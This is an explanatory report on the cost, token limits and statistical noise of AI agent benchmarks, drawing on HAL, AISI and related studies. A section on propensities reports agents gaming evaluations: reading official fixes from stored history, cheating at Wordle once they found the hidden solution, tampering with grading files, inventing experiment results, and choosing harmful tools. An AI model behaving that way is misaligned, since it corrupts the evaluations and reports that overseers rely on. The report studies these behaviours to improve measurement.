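In HAL's results, the most expensive model run was on the accuracy-cost frontier for one of the nine benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues found that, on average, fewer than a third of the tested models were on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1, which had the highest token prices, was on it for one of the eight benchmarks it ran on. GPT-5 and o4-mini at its low reasoning setting were each on it for four of nine, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven.

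Gemini's seven appearances on HAL's hull are weaker evidence of quality than they look, because a very cheap model can appear there with a poor score. The hull starts at zero cost and zero accuracy, so the first agent along it is always the one with the most accuracy per dollar.

Two set-ups with similar scores on the 300 tasks of Online Mind2Web had very different costs. GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold solved 42.3% of the tasks for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold solved 40.0% for $1,577. The difference in accuracy is about seven tasks, too few to establish that either set-up is more accurate, but the ninefold difference in cost is unlikely to be due to chance. HAL presents the pair as evidence of how much scaffolds matter. But the set-ups also use different models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to the scaffold.

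HAL's live leaderboard has a case similar to the 2024 experiment. On SciCode, where the task is to implement scientific algorithms, Kapoor and colleagues list o4-mini without an agent scaffold at 9.2% for $1.74, and o3 with a tool-using scaffold at 9.2% for $111.11. The extra $109 bought no visible improvement, although scores this low depend on only a handful of solved problems.

Paying for more reasoning was also an unreliable way to raise accuracy. HAL compared higher and lower reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting had equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Most settings were run only once, so some of these 21 results are probably noise, but there would have been far fewer of them if extra reasoning had a large and consistent benefit.

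These frontiers go out of date quickly. Opus 4.1 appeared on only one, for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. Its best run there scored 51.1% for $412. Claude Opus 4.5, in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, later scored 77.8% for $87, and 95.5% after HAL's team corrected grading errors by hand. The scaffold alone doesn't explain the improvement, because Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% for $332 in the same scaffold, according to Princeton University's HAL page *Claude Code*. HAL has since paused adding new models while its team works on measuring reliability.

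### When prices change

The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. A cut of that size can change which agents are on the frontier even if the agents behave exactly as before. If agent D in the example above became 80% cheaper, it would cost $0.80 per attempt. It would then beat B outright and push A off HAL's hull by offering more accuracy per dollar. C would keep its place only because of its two extra points of accuracy.

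Counting tokens avoids this problem but produces a different ranking. Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when HAL counted tokens, but in only one when it used dollars, because the model used few tokens for its accuracy but each token was expensive. Token counts are also hard to compare across models, since a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

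*AI Agents That Matter* recommends choosing a cost measure based on the purpose of the evaluation. A researcher testing whether a new training method works should avoid dollar costs, because prices change over time and large companies can offer lower ones. Someone choosing an agent for a product should use dollar costs at current prices. The paper recommends publishing input and output token counts alongside the dollar figure so that readers can recalculate the cost at today's prices. For long agent runs, evaluators would also need to report the number of cached tokens, because caching accounts for much of the variation in what a run could cost.

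Even an accurate benchmark cost may not match the cost of using the agent in practice. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of NovelQA, in which a model receives a whole novel and then all the questions about it at once. On this benchmark, a system that retrieves only the relevant passages costs half as much as one that reads the whole book. But real users ask questions one at a time, so the second system would have to process the book again for each question. Under those conditions, the retrieval system was more than 20 times cheaper.

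The cost of a run also excludes what the developer spent designing the agent. In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues used an automated search to find cheaper prompts for a question-answering agent. Running costs fell by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The search cost about $3 to $4, which the savings recovered after about 1,350 questions, so a group that runs a 100-task benchmark once would lose money on the search.

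### Fixed budgets, fixed scores and cost per success

A frontier of accuracy against cost shows the options but not which is best. METR's 2026 review of capability metrics describes several ways to get a single number, each suited to a different question.

*Score at fixed spending* gives every agent the same budget, say $2 per task, and compares the results. METR describes it as the typical way to report evaluations. It works well if scores level off at a fairly low budget. If scores are still rising at the chosen budget, the ranking may depend on that choice.

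*Spending at fixed score* is the cost of reaching a set standard. To solve half the tasks in one attempt each, C needs $3 per task and D needs $4, while A and B cannot reach that standard at any price. Gundlach and colleagues used this approach to measure how fast a given level of ability gets cheaper. *AI Trends*, by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, charts it as the cost per task of models above set capability thresholds. The measure misses progress when a new model solves tasks that no earlier model could solve at any price but is no cheaper on the old ones.

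*Cost-of-pass* is the expected cost of one correct answer. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it as

*v = C / R*

where C is the average cost of an attempt and R is the probability that an attempt succeeds. The formula assumes that someone repeats the task until it succeeds and that the attempts are independent. The expected number of attempts, N, then satisfies N = 1 + (1 − R) × N: one attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − R the process starts again. Hence N = 1/R.

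Dividing each invented agent's cost by its accuracy gives $1.67 per success for A, $5.56 for B, $5.00 for C and $6.90 for D. A is the cheapest per success. It is also the first agent on HAL's hull, because the agent with the lowest cost per success also has the highest accuracy per dollar.

That calculation treats every task as equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose A always solves the same 30 tasks out of 100 and never solves the rest. Its cost-of-pass is then $0.50 on those 30 tasks and infinite on the other 70, because retrying never solves them. For this reason, Erol and colleagues calculate cost-of-pass separately for each task. To keep the average finite, they include a human expert as an alternative and use the cheaper option on each task.

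Including the cost of an expert for the tasks an agent can't solve can reverse the ranking. Suppose the expert charges $50 per task. With A, 30 of 100 tasks cost $0.50 each and the other 70 cost $50 each, an average of $35.15. If C always solves the same 60 tasks, at $3 each, the average with C is $21.80. C is then cheaper overall, even though each of its successes costs more, because it leaves fewer tasks for the expert. These averages assume that the user knows in advance which tasks to give to the expert. Trying the agent on every task first would raise them to $35.50 and $23.00, and C would still be cheaper.

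Erol and colleagues applied the measure to ten models and six sets of questions. On two-digit addition, a correct answer from Llama-3.1-8B cost about 1/400 as much as one from OpenAI's o1. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the average cost with an expert as a backup was $15.33 for Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 for the reasoning model o3-mini. They also found that majority voting and asking a model to revise its own answer rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the cost. The models are now old, and the tasks were single questions. The method is harder to apply to agents because estimating R for each task takes several attempts, and each attempt can cost dollars.

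None of these measures is obviously right for a safety evaluator, who often wants to know the most that an agent can do, whatever it costs. An agent that can build a weapon for $5,000 is dangerous even if it is poor value, and prices have been falling so fast that it may soon be cheap. METR's review includes a measure closer to this need, called *score at practical plateau*, in which the evaluator keeps raising the budget until extra spending adds little. In its own research on the length of tasks that agents can complete, METR set token limits high enough for success rates to level off. The weakness of this approach is that some scores may never level off.

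Cost-of-pass, the expected cost of one success, can be useful in safety work because a low success rate is not always reassuring. If an agent breaks into a computer system in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $5, an attacker can expect to spend $250 per successful break-in. This estimate holds only if the attacker can retry freely and failed attempts don't alert the defenders.

### Which leaderboards publish cost

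By late 2026 several major agent leaderboards, including HAL, published costs, but they don't measure the same thing. Artificial Analysis publishes them for two indexes, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* and *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. ARC Prize publishes them for its own puzzles and games. Arena, which ranks models by how they perform for its users, publishes them for the tasks people bring to its agents.

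| Leaderboard | Unit of cost | Basis of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| HAL, Kapoor and colleagues | one run of a benchmark | tokens logged for every call |
| Artificial Analysis, both indexes | one task | the provider's token counts and the model's typical rate of cache use |
| ARC Prize | one task | public retail prices, from a single run |
| Arena | one task from a real user | at most the first three tasks of each session |

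Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, also lists a dollar cost for each entry on its version 2.1 leaderboard. The top two entries scored 83.8% for $553 and 83.1% for $2,059, and the difference in score is within the leaderboard's stated margins of about one point. Only three of the 17 entries are on the plain Pareto frontier: the leader, one at 80.4% for $439 and one at 79.3% for $134. If mixtures are allowed, with each task randomly assigned to one of two agents, only the leader and the $134 entry remain on the frontier, because a mixture of those two would score higher than the $439 entry for the same cost.

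How a leaderboard treats cached input can change such rankings. Suppose agent X reads 10 million tokens and agent Y reads 6 million, both at $5 per million for new input and $0.50 for cached input. A leaderboard that ignores caching would list X at $50 and Y at $30. But if 90% of X's input comes from the cache and only half of Y's does, X actually costs $9.50 and Y $16.50.

Artificial Analysis calculates cost from the token counts in its test run and live measurements of the model's typical cache hit rate, rather than the hit rate in the run itself. This keeps scheduling accidents, such as a delay that let the cache expire, from affecting the published cost. But a long agent loop may reuse more text than typical traffic does, in which case the published cost will be too high. The *Coding Agent Index* switched to this method in November 2026, so a change in an agent's listed cost since the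 autumn may be due to the new method.

The company's definition of cost per task has changed too. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the figure in June, it divided a model's total cost by the number of tasks. Its *Benchmarking Methodology* now describes an average across benchmarks, weighted as in the overall index. The same document defines a "blended price" for comparing price lists, based on seven cached tokens and two new input tokens for every output token. That ratio is a poor guide to agent costs, because the 100-step attempt worked out earlier had over 200 input tokens for every output token.

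Zero costs need particular care. Artificial Analysis lists three models at $0.00 per task on Terminal-Bench 4.0. This could reflect rounding, a free offer or a missing price. In any of these cases, a model with a listed cost of zero can be on the frontier with almost any score.

Arena has a different problem because its costs come from more than 1.7 million sessions of real use. Users stay longer with models they like, and later tasks in a session cost more because the history is longer, so a simple average would make popular models look expensive. Arena reduces this bias by counting only the first three tasks, but this leaves out some of the most expensive work, so its figures probably understate the cost of long sessions. The site can draw its frontier at the 25th, 50th or 95th percentile of cost per task. The 95th is the most useful for anyone worried about an unexpected bill.

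ARC Prize spends at most $10,000 on a run, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than that. Some of the costs shown are provisional, based on the prices of a related model. HAL left out Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web after estimating that the evaluation would cost about $20,000. These omissions matter little to a buyer looking for good value, but a safety evaluator may be missing the runs that would have shown the most an agent can do.

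## Scores measured under a token limit

Evaluators nearly always limit each attempt, because an agent that can't solve a task may otherwise keep running up costs. Most benchmarks then count an attempt that reaches the limit as a failure, the same as a wrong answer, even though the agent had not finished and might have succeeded with a higher limit.

Statisticians would call a run that reaches its token limit before finishing a censored observation. When a medical trial ends, researchers know that the surviving patients lived at least that long, but not how much longer they will live. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applies the idea to language models answering mathematics questions. In one example, a small open-weight model had 4,096 tokens to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One response gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens, and another gave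 a wrong answer, 353, after 3,032. A third was testing small primes one at a time and had got to 43 when the tokens ran out. It might well have reached 97 with a higher limit.

An agent's chance of success under a token limit is its chance of finishing within the limit multiplied by the chance that a finished answer is correct. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, solves 50, gets 20 wrong and reaches the limit in 30. Its score is 50%. Without the limit, it would have scored between 50% and 80%, depending on how many of the 30 would have succeeded. Leaving out those 30 gives 71%, which is a fair estimate of the score without the limit only if unfinished attempts would have gone as well as finished ones. They probably would not have, since harder tasks tend to take longer.

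### What AISI tested

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much these limits matter in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026). It ran six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks and added its existing results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, one covering ten models and the other five. The combined results cover 12 different models, and each model made five attempts per task in each condition.

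The limits ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. Whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older steps with a summary. Agents could submit up to 999 answers instead of one. In one condition, the scaffold told the agent whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. In the other, it told the agent only that the answer had been saved. To save tokens, a judge model ended attempts in which the agent kept submitting the same answer. The cybersecurity results came only from attempts with correctness feedback.

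| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token limit | Limit tested | Average gain above usual limit | Models still improving at tested limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | all six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | some |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | mostly newer ones |
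| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | one without feedback, two with it |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | none |
| Capture-the-flag (short hacking tasks) | 71 | not given | 50 million | not given | all ten |
| The Last Ones (one long simulated attack) | 1 | not given | 100 million | not given | three of five |

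Where the usual limit is a range, the gain is measured from the upper end. AISI calculated these ranges itself by converting time and step limits.

The gain on Terminal-Bench looks small because 7.3 million tokens is already close to 10 million. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores rise by about 9 points on Terminal-Bench, 12 on FrontierMath, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench. An evaluator with a limit at the low end of the usual range would miss much more. According to AISI's summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

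The FrontierMath gain is uncertain, since 11.7 points on 12 tasks is only one or two tasks. The study's test for "still improving" is also lenient. A model passes if its score is rising by at least 1 point per tenfold increase, which is about 0.3 points over the last doubling. On Terminal-Bench, three extra successes in a model's 860 attempts would meet that threshold. Average growth was well above the threshold on Terminal-Bench but almost exactly at it on SWE-Bench Pro, which may be why the models show no clear pattern there.

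Agents solved about 8% of the capture-the-flag tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens, which is about six tasks if that figure refers to all 71. The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. That would explain why HealthBench scores level off early.

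In the same study, 65.8% of attempts on Terminal-Bench with feedback succeeded, 21.0% ended because the agent was repeating itself, and 13.2% ran out of tokens. The attempts that ran out might have succeeded with more tokens, so if the repeated answers count as real failures, the success rate without a token limit would be between 65.8% and 79.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, only 0.3% of attempts ran out, so a higher limit could hardly have changed the score.

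### More answers or more attempts

Much of the improvement came from letting agents submit again. Compared with the first answer alone, repeated submission raised success by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on Terminal-Bench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 25 points with feedback and 9 without. It also helped a little on SWE-Bench Pro but had no clear effect on the other three benchmarks.

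These gains were measured with lenient scoring, which counts an attempt as solved if any of its answers is correct. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, results without feedback fell on most benchmarks.

They also compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget. At the highest budget tested, splitting raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 66% to 72% on Terminal-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, splitting helped only once the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models benefited less from splitting, and some did worse with it. On long tasks, a group with a small budget per task would therefore do better to pay for one full attempt than for ten short ones.

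### Why newer models gain more

Agents use more tokens on tasks that take people longer. AISI compared human time with token use on 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, using the successful attempt with the fewest tokens for each. A task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. The relationship is loose, but it means a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

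Older models failed most of those tasks anyway. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post on work with the security company Irregular, they lost track of what they had done and recovered badly from mistakes. Extra tokens helped them little. Newer models can keep making progress on a long task, but only if the token limit is high enough. Under a low limit, both generations may solve the same short tasks and get similar scores.

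McFadyen and colleagues separated the progress between model generations into three parts on six of the benchmarks, leaving out The Last Ones. Newer models solved a wider range of tasks on all six, succeeded more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens per solved task on four. A small token limit hides part of this progress because much of it was in solving harder tasks. If the improvement had been mainly in efficiency, a small limit would have shown it well, since the newer models would have finished more tasks within the limit.

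Token limits can have a large effect on forecasts. AISI estimates how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in the estimate was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, which shortens the estimated doubling time by more than a third.

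Newer models made better use of extra tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but showed little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks. They also did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. The newest model in the June study dates from April 2026, so the study can't show where current models' scores level off.

### The price of a high limit

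Testing one model in one condition takes five attempts at each of 86 Terminal-Bench tasks. With a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, the total could reach 4.3 billion tokens. That many would cost $2,150 to $21,500 before output charges, using the earlier example's prices of $0.50 per million cached input tokens and $5 per million new ones. Testing all six models in both conditions could cost up to twelve times as much.

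These are upper bounds, because many attempts stop early. Without feedback, 34.5% of the Terminal-Bench attempts used the whole allowance. Those attempts alone would use about 1.5 billion tokens for an average model, so the input would cost at least $740 to $7,400. With feedback, the same calculation gives a minimum of about $280 to $2,800.

AISI's bills suggest that costs closer to the bottom of these ranges are realistic. In the March tests, attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $5 per million tokens, an attempt that used the full limit would have cost $250. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at all 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

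An evaluator can get the score at every lower token limit by paying for only one set of long attempts, if the scaffold records how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. METR warns that these scores can differ from those of separate attempts run with lower limits, because an agent that knows its budget may plan differently.

Raising the token limit eventually becomes poor value. AISI found that each doubling of the limit added about the same number of points. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds three points, gaining another three would require raising the limit to 20 million. AISI and Irregular suggest choosing the limit with the lowest cost per success, but an agent may be able to solve harder tasks above that limit.

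Readers often can't tell whether a published score has this problem. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including benchmark papers, company announcements and leaderboards, and found that 69% did not state a token limit.

### Reasoning effort is a different setting

HAL found that a higher reasoning setting failed to raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This may not conflict with AISI's results, because the two studies varied different things. HAL varied how much a model could reason within each call. It compared no reasoning with an allowance of 4,096 tokens for three Claude models, and the low and high settings for o4-mini. AISI kept the reasoning allowance at 16,000 tokens per call and varied the token limit for the whole attempt.

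A larger total token limit lets an agent run another test, find a mistake and start again. More reasoning per call may improve each step but doesn't guarantee more steps. HAL's data fit AISI's result reasonably well, since higher token use was associated with higher accuracy on six of its nine benchmarks.

HAL's result is also specific to models from 2025. On *OccuBench* (2026), a set of simulated professional tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 54.7% without reasoning and 82.2% at its highest reasoning setting, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 3.6 points between low and maximum effort. On financial spreadsheets in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1's average score rose from 86.9 at low effort to 90.1 at maximum.

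A higher effort setting does not guarantee a higher score, even on recent models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol's two highest effort settings on Terminal-Bench. At the highest setting, the model solved five tasks it had failed at the setting below but failed eight it had solved there, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. With one attempt per task, a drop this small could easily be chance.

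On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort setting, raising the setting from low to the highest level increased the average number of calls from 14.7 to 28.4 and the cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Higher effort could therefore lower a score under a tight token limit by using up the tokens before the task is finished.

Raising the limit does not help if the agent stops before reaching it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a budget of either 30 or 100 tool calls. The model made about 14 searches in both cases, and its accuracy hardly changed. AISI avoided this problem by prompting agents to continue after each answer.

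### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Safety evaluators test an agent's capabilities, such as whether it can break into a server. They also test its propensities, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. For example, an agent might tend to cheat when an honest solution is available.

Small budgets push capability scores in a known direction. Under AISI's scoring, a success at 2 million tokens still counts at 10 million, so a higher limit can only add successes. (This assumes that the successes are genuine. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often read the official fix in the software's stored history: on 15.9% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest.)

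It is unclear whether a token limit makes measured propensities too high or too low. Some evidence suggests that short tests miss bad behaviour. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, linked tasks into chains of up to seven and found that agents generally cheated more in longer chains. But longer chains also offer more opportunities to cheat, and each model attempted only five chains of each length. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten games of Wordle in a row with the solution hidden in a place they could access. They often needed several games to find it, and after that they almost always cheated again. A test that stopped after two games would have missed much of the cheating.

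A tight limit could also make agents behave worse. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, argue that an agent with too few steps left may skip safety checks to finish the task. Their preliminary experiment tested long tasks rather than tight limits. Agents broke more of the user's constraints when tasks ran past 50 steps, but they may have forgotten the constraints rather than been willing to break them. Thaman's tests include a suggestive case in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented the results of a machine-learning task and cited "time constraints" in its reasoning, although the system prompt had not mentioned any.

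Whether the agent knows about the token limit probably matters, because an agent that knows can work differently from the start, whereas a hidden limit only cuts the attempt short.

Censoring also affects propensity rates. Suppose an agent tampers with a grading file in 9 of 100 attempts, and 40 of the attempts hit the token limit before the agent reaches the file. The agent tampers in 9% of all attempts, but in 15% of the 60 in which it reaches the file.

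Paying for longer attempts would not be enough to establish an agent's propensity for harmful actions, because other test conditions also affect the result. In *PropensityBench* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini chose harmful tools in 15.8% of cases when the tools' names hinted at the danger and in 59.3% when they did not.

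## How many repeated runs a result needs

Even with a generous token limit, a benchmark score depends partly on luck. A benchmark holds only a sample of the tasks an agent might face, and an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Adding tasks reduces the error from both sources, while repeating attempts at the same tasks reduces only the second.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked out this split for language models, and Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, applied it to agents. For n tasks with k attempts at each:

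*variance of the mean score = between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (n × k)*

Between-task variance measures how much the agent's chance of success varies across tasks. Within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success on a given task. This product is zero for a task the agent always or never solves, and highest when p is 50%. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

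For example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on half of a large pool of tasks and 30% of the time on the other half would average 60%. Each half lies 30 points from the average, so the between-task variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The within-task variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. The last column is based on the 100-step attempt in the first section, which cost about $8 with caching.

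| Tasks | Attempts at each | Standard error | Cost at $8 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 6.9 points | $400 |
| 50 | 8 | 4.7 points | $3,200 |
| 50 | unlimited | 4.2 points | unlimited |
| 400 | 1 | 2.4 points | $3,200 |

Spending eight times as much cuts the error by a third if the extra money goes to repeated runs, and by nearly two thirds if it goes to new tasks.

### When repeats are worth buying

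Repeated runs can narrow an interval by at most a fraction 1 − √ρ, where ρ is the between-task share of total variance (the intraclass correlation). In the example, ρ is 0.09/0.24, so the limit is 39%.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this limit in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by giving 16 models 99 programming problems five times each. The limit was 14% for the median model and 23% at most, because the models passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The models gave single responses without tools, and agents can be more erratic. Mustahsan and colleagues made 64 attempts at each question in GAIA, the web-search benchmark that HAL also uses. Their values of ρ imply limits of 12% to 25% on the two easier levels. On the hardest level, the limit was 21% for GPT-5 and 45% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o solved only 6.6% there, so its figure is based on few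 successes.

If a benchmark has unused tasks, one attempt at each is the most precise way to spend a fixed number of attempts. Repeats start to pay when someone would have to write and check new tasks. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of attempts per task as

*k = √(within-task variance × cost of a new task / (between-task variance × cost of an attempt))*

If a new task cost $200 to make, the example agent should attempt each task six or seven times when an attempt costs $8, but only twice when it costs $90.

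It is also a mistake to treat 50 tasks with eight attempts each as 400 independent results. For the example agent, that gives a standard error of 2.4 points. The correct figure is 4.7 points when estimating how well the agent does on tasks of this kind, and 1.9 points when estimating only how well it does on these 50. Zhou and colleagues found errors of about a factor of two in both directions in their own data. With correct intervals, they could not distinguish 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard. Mustahsan and colleagues give both formulas, with the faulty one a page before the correct one.

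Counting repeated runs as independent can also create a false difference between two models. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which each model gives exactly the same answers on every run. The repeats add no information, but if they are counted as independent, enough of them will make any difference statistically significant.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

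Repeated runs reduce error much more when two agents attempt the same tasks, because a hard task lowers both scores and much of the between-task variance cancels. Suppose one agent is better than the other by the same small margin on every task. The only error in the measured difference then comes from random variation between attempts at the same task. On 50 shared tasks, the standard error of the difference is 7.7 points with one attempt per task and 2.7 with eight, a cut of nearly two thirds. If each agent had a separate set of 50 tasks, the standard errors would be 9.8 and 6.6 points.

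Real agents differ in which tasks they find hard, so some between-task variance remains. In Miller's worked example, two models answer the same 198 questions, and their chances of success have a correlation of 0.5. Going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference that the test would usually detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Those figures actually correspond to a correlation of one third. At 0.5 they would be about 12.9 and 6.8.)

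Repeated runs alone can show only which agent is better on the tasks tested. A clear win on 50 tasks might not hold on another 50.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest direct measurement for agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all. Across the combinations, the gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. This is roughly the spread that independent chance on each task would produce, since the formula gives about 1.7 points for 500 fixed tasks with the example's within-task variance.

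Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation. In one pair of attempts at that setting, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a fault in the web framework Django. One attempt continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded. Lowering the temperature can also change the result. DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold. For this reason, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

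Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes 9 runs of each, and a one-point difference takes 36. These figures assume the median standard deviation, a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Nine runs are 4,500 attempts per agent, which cost $36,000 at $8 per attempt. A smaller benchmark would not reduce the cost. With 50 tasks of the same kind instead of 500, each run would be about three times as noisy, so the test would take nearly 90 runs per agent and about the same number of attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that the expense is a real problem for academic groups, including their own.

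Variation between runs differs from benchmark to benchmark. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks graded by a model. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the 95 results in each run had been independent, the expected standard deviation would have been at most 4.7 points at the runs' average score. Something probably shifted many results together, such as a tool that failed for a whole run, although with only 23 runs the difference could be due to chance.

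In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the standard deviation over three runs was only 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6, and their ranking did not change. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Rerunning just the judge on fixed records gave standard deviations of 0.8 to 0.95 points. Much of the variation may therefore come from the grading, which is usually cheaper to repeat than the attempts.

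Many teams care about a single task, so they can't reduce the variation between runs by averaging over tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts late flights. They made 52 attempts with each of six pairings of scaffold and model, and scored each resulting program by the chance that it ranked a late flight above an on-time one. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst pairing averages. With three attempts per pairing, comparisons put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliable comparisons would have needed about 39 to 113 attempts per pairing.

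Keeping the best rule-abiding program from three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081. A team that only wants a better program therefore needs far fewer runs than it would need to tell which agent is better.

### Succeeding every time

An average score doesn't tell a user whether an agent that solved a task today will solve it again tomorrow. Pass^k measures this. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. For the example agent at k = 8:

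*pass^8 = ½ × 0.9⁸ + ½ × 0.3⁸ = 21.5%*

The example agent, which averages 60%, therefore completes about 22% of tasks in all eight of eight attempts (pass^8), nearly all of them from the easier half. An agent with a 60% chance on every task would have the same average but a pass^8 of 1.7%, so the average alone does not determine pass^k. The more familiar pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, would be 97% for the example agent at k = 8.

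Measuring pass^k takes at least k attempts per task. If c of m attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes, C(c, k)/C(m, k). With 8 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power instead gives 33%, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average.

Real agents show similar drops. Hugging Face cites a success rate that fell from 60% on one run to 25% over eight on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt but only 15.5% in all five attempts. The stronger Devstral-2 fell from 63.5% to 49.1%.

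In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with five attempts per task. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked each agent how confident it was. Their twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness to these changes, predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its success) and safety.

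Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years, and reliability barely improved on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study used one scaffold per benchmark, so other scaffolds might give different results.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores the consistency of an agent's outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate. The score is 1 if all attempts have the same outcome and 0 if they split evenly. The 15 agents on the tracker score between 0.55 and 0.87. Allowing for the small number of attempts, these scores correspond to within-task variances of about 0.04 to 0.14, so the example agent is slightly less consistent than any of them. For such agents, one run on 50 fixed tasks would have a standard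 error of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. High consistency doesn't prove quality, since the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scores 0.80 because it usually fails.

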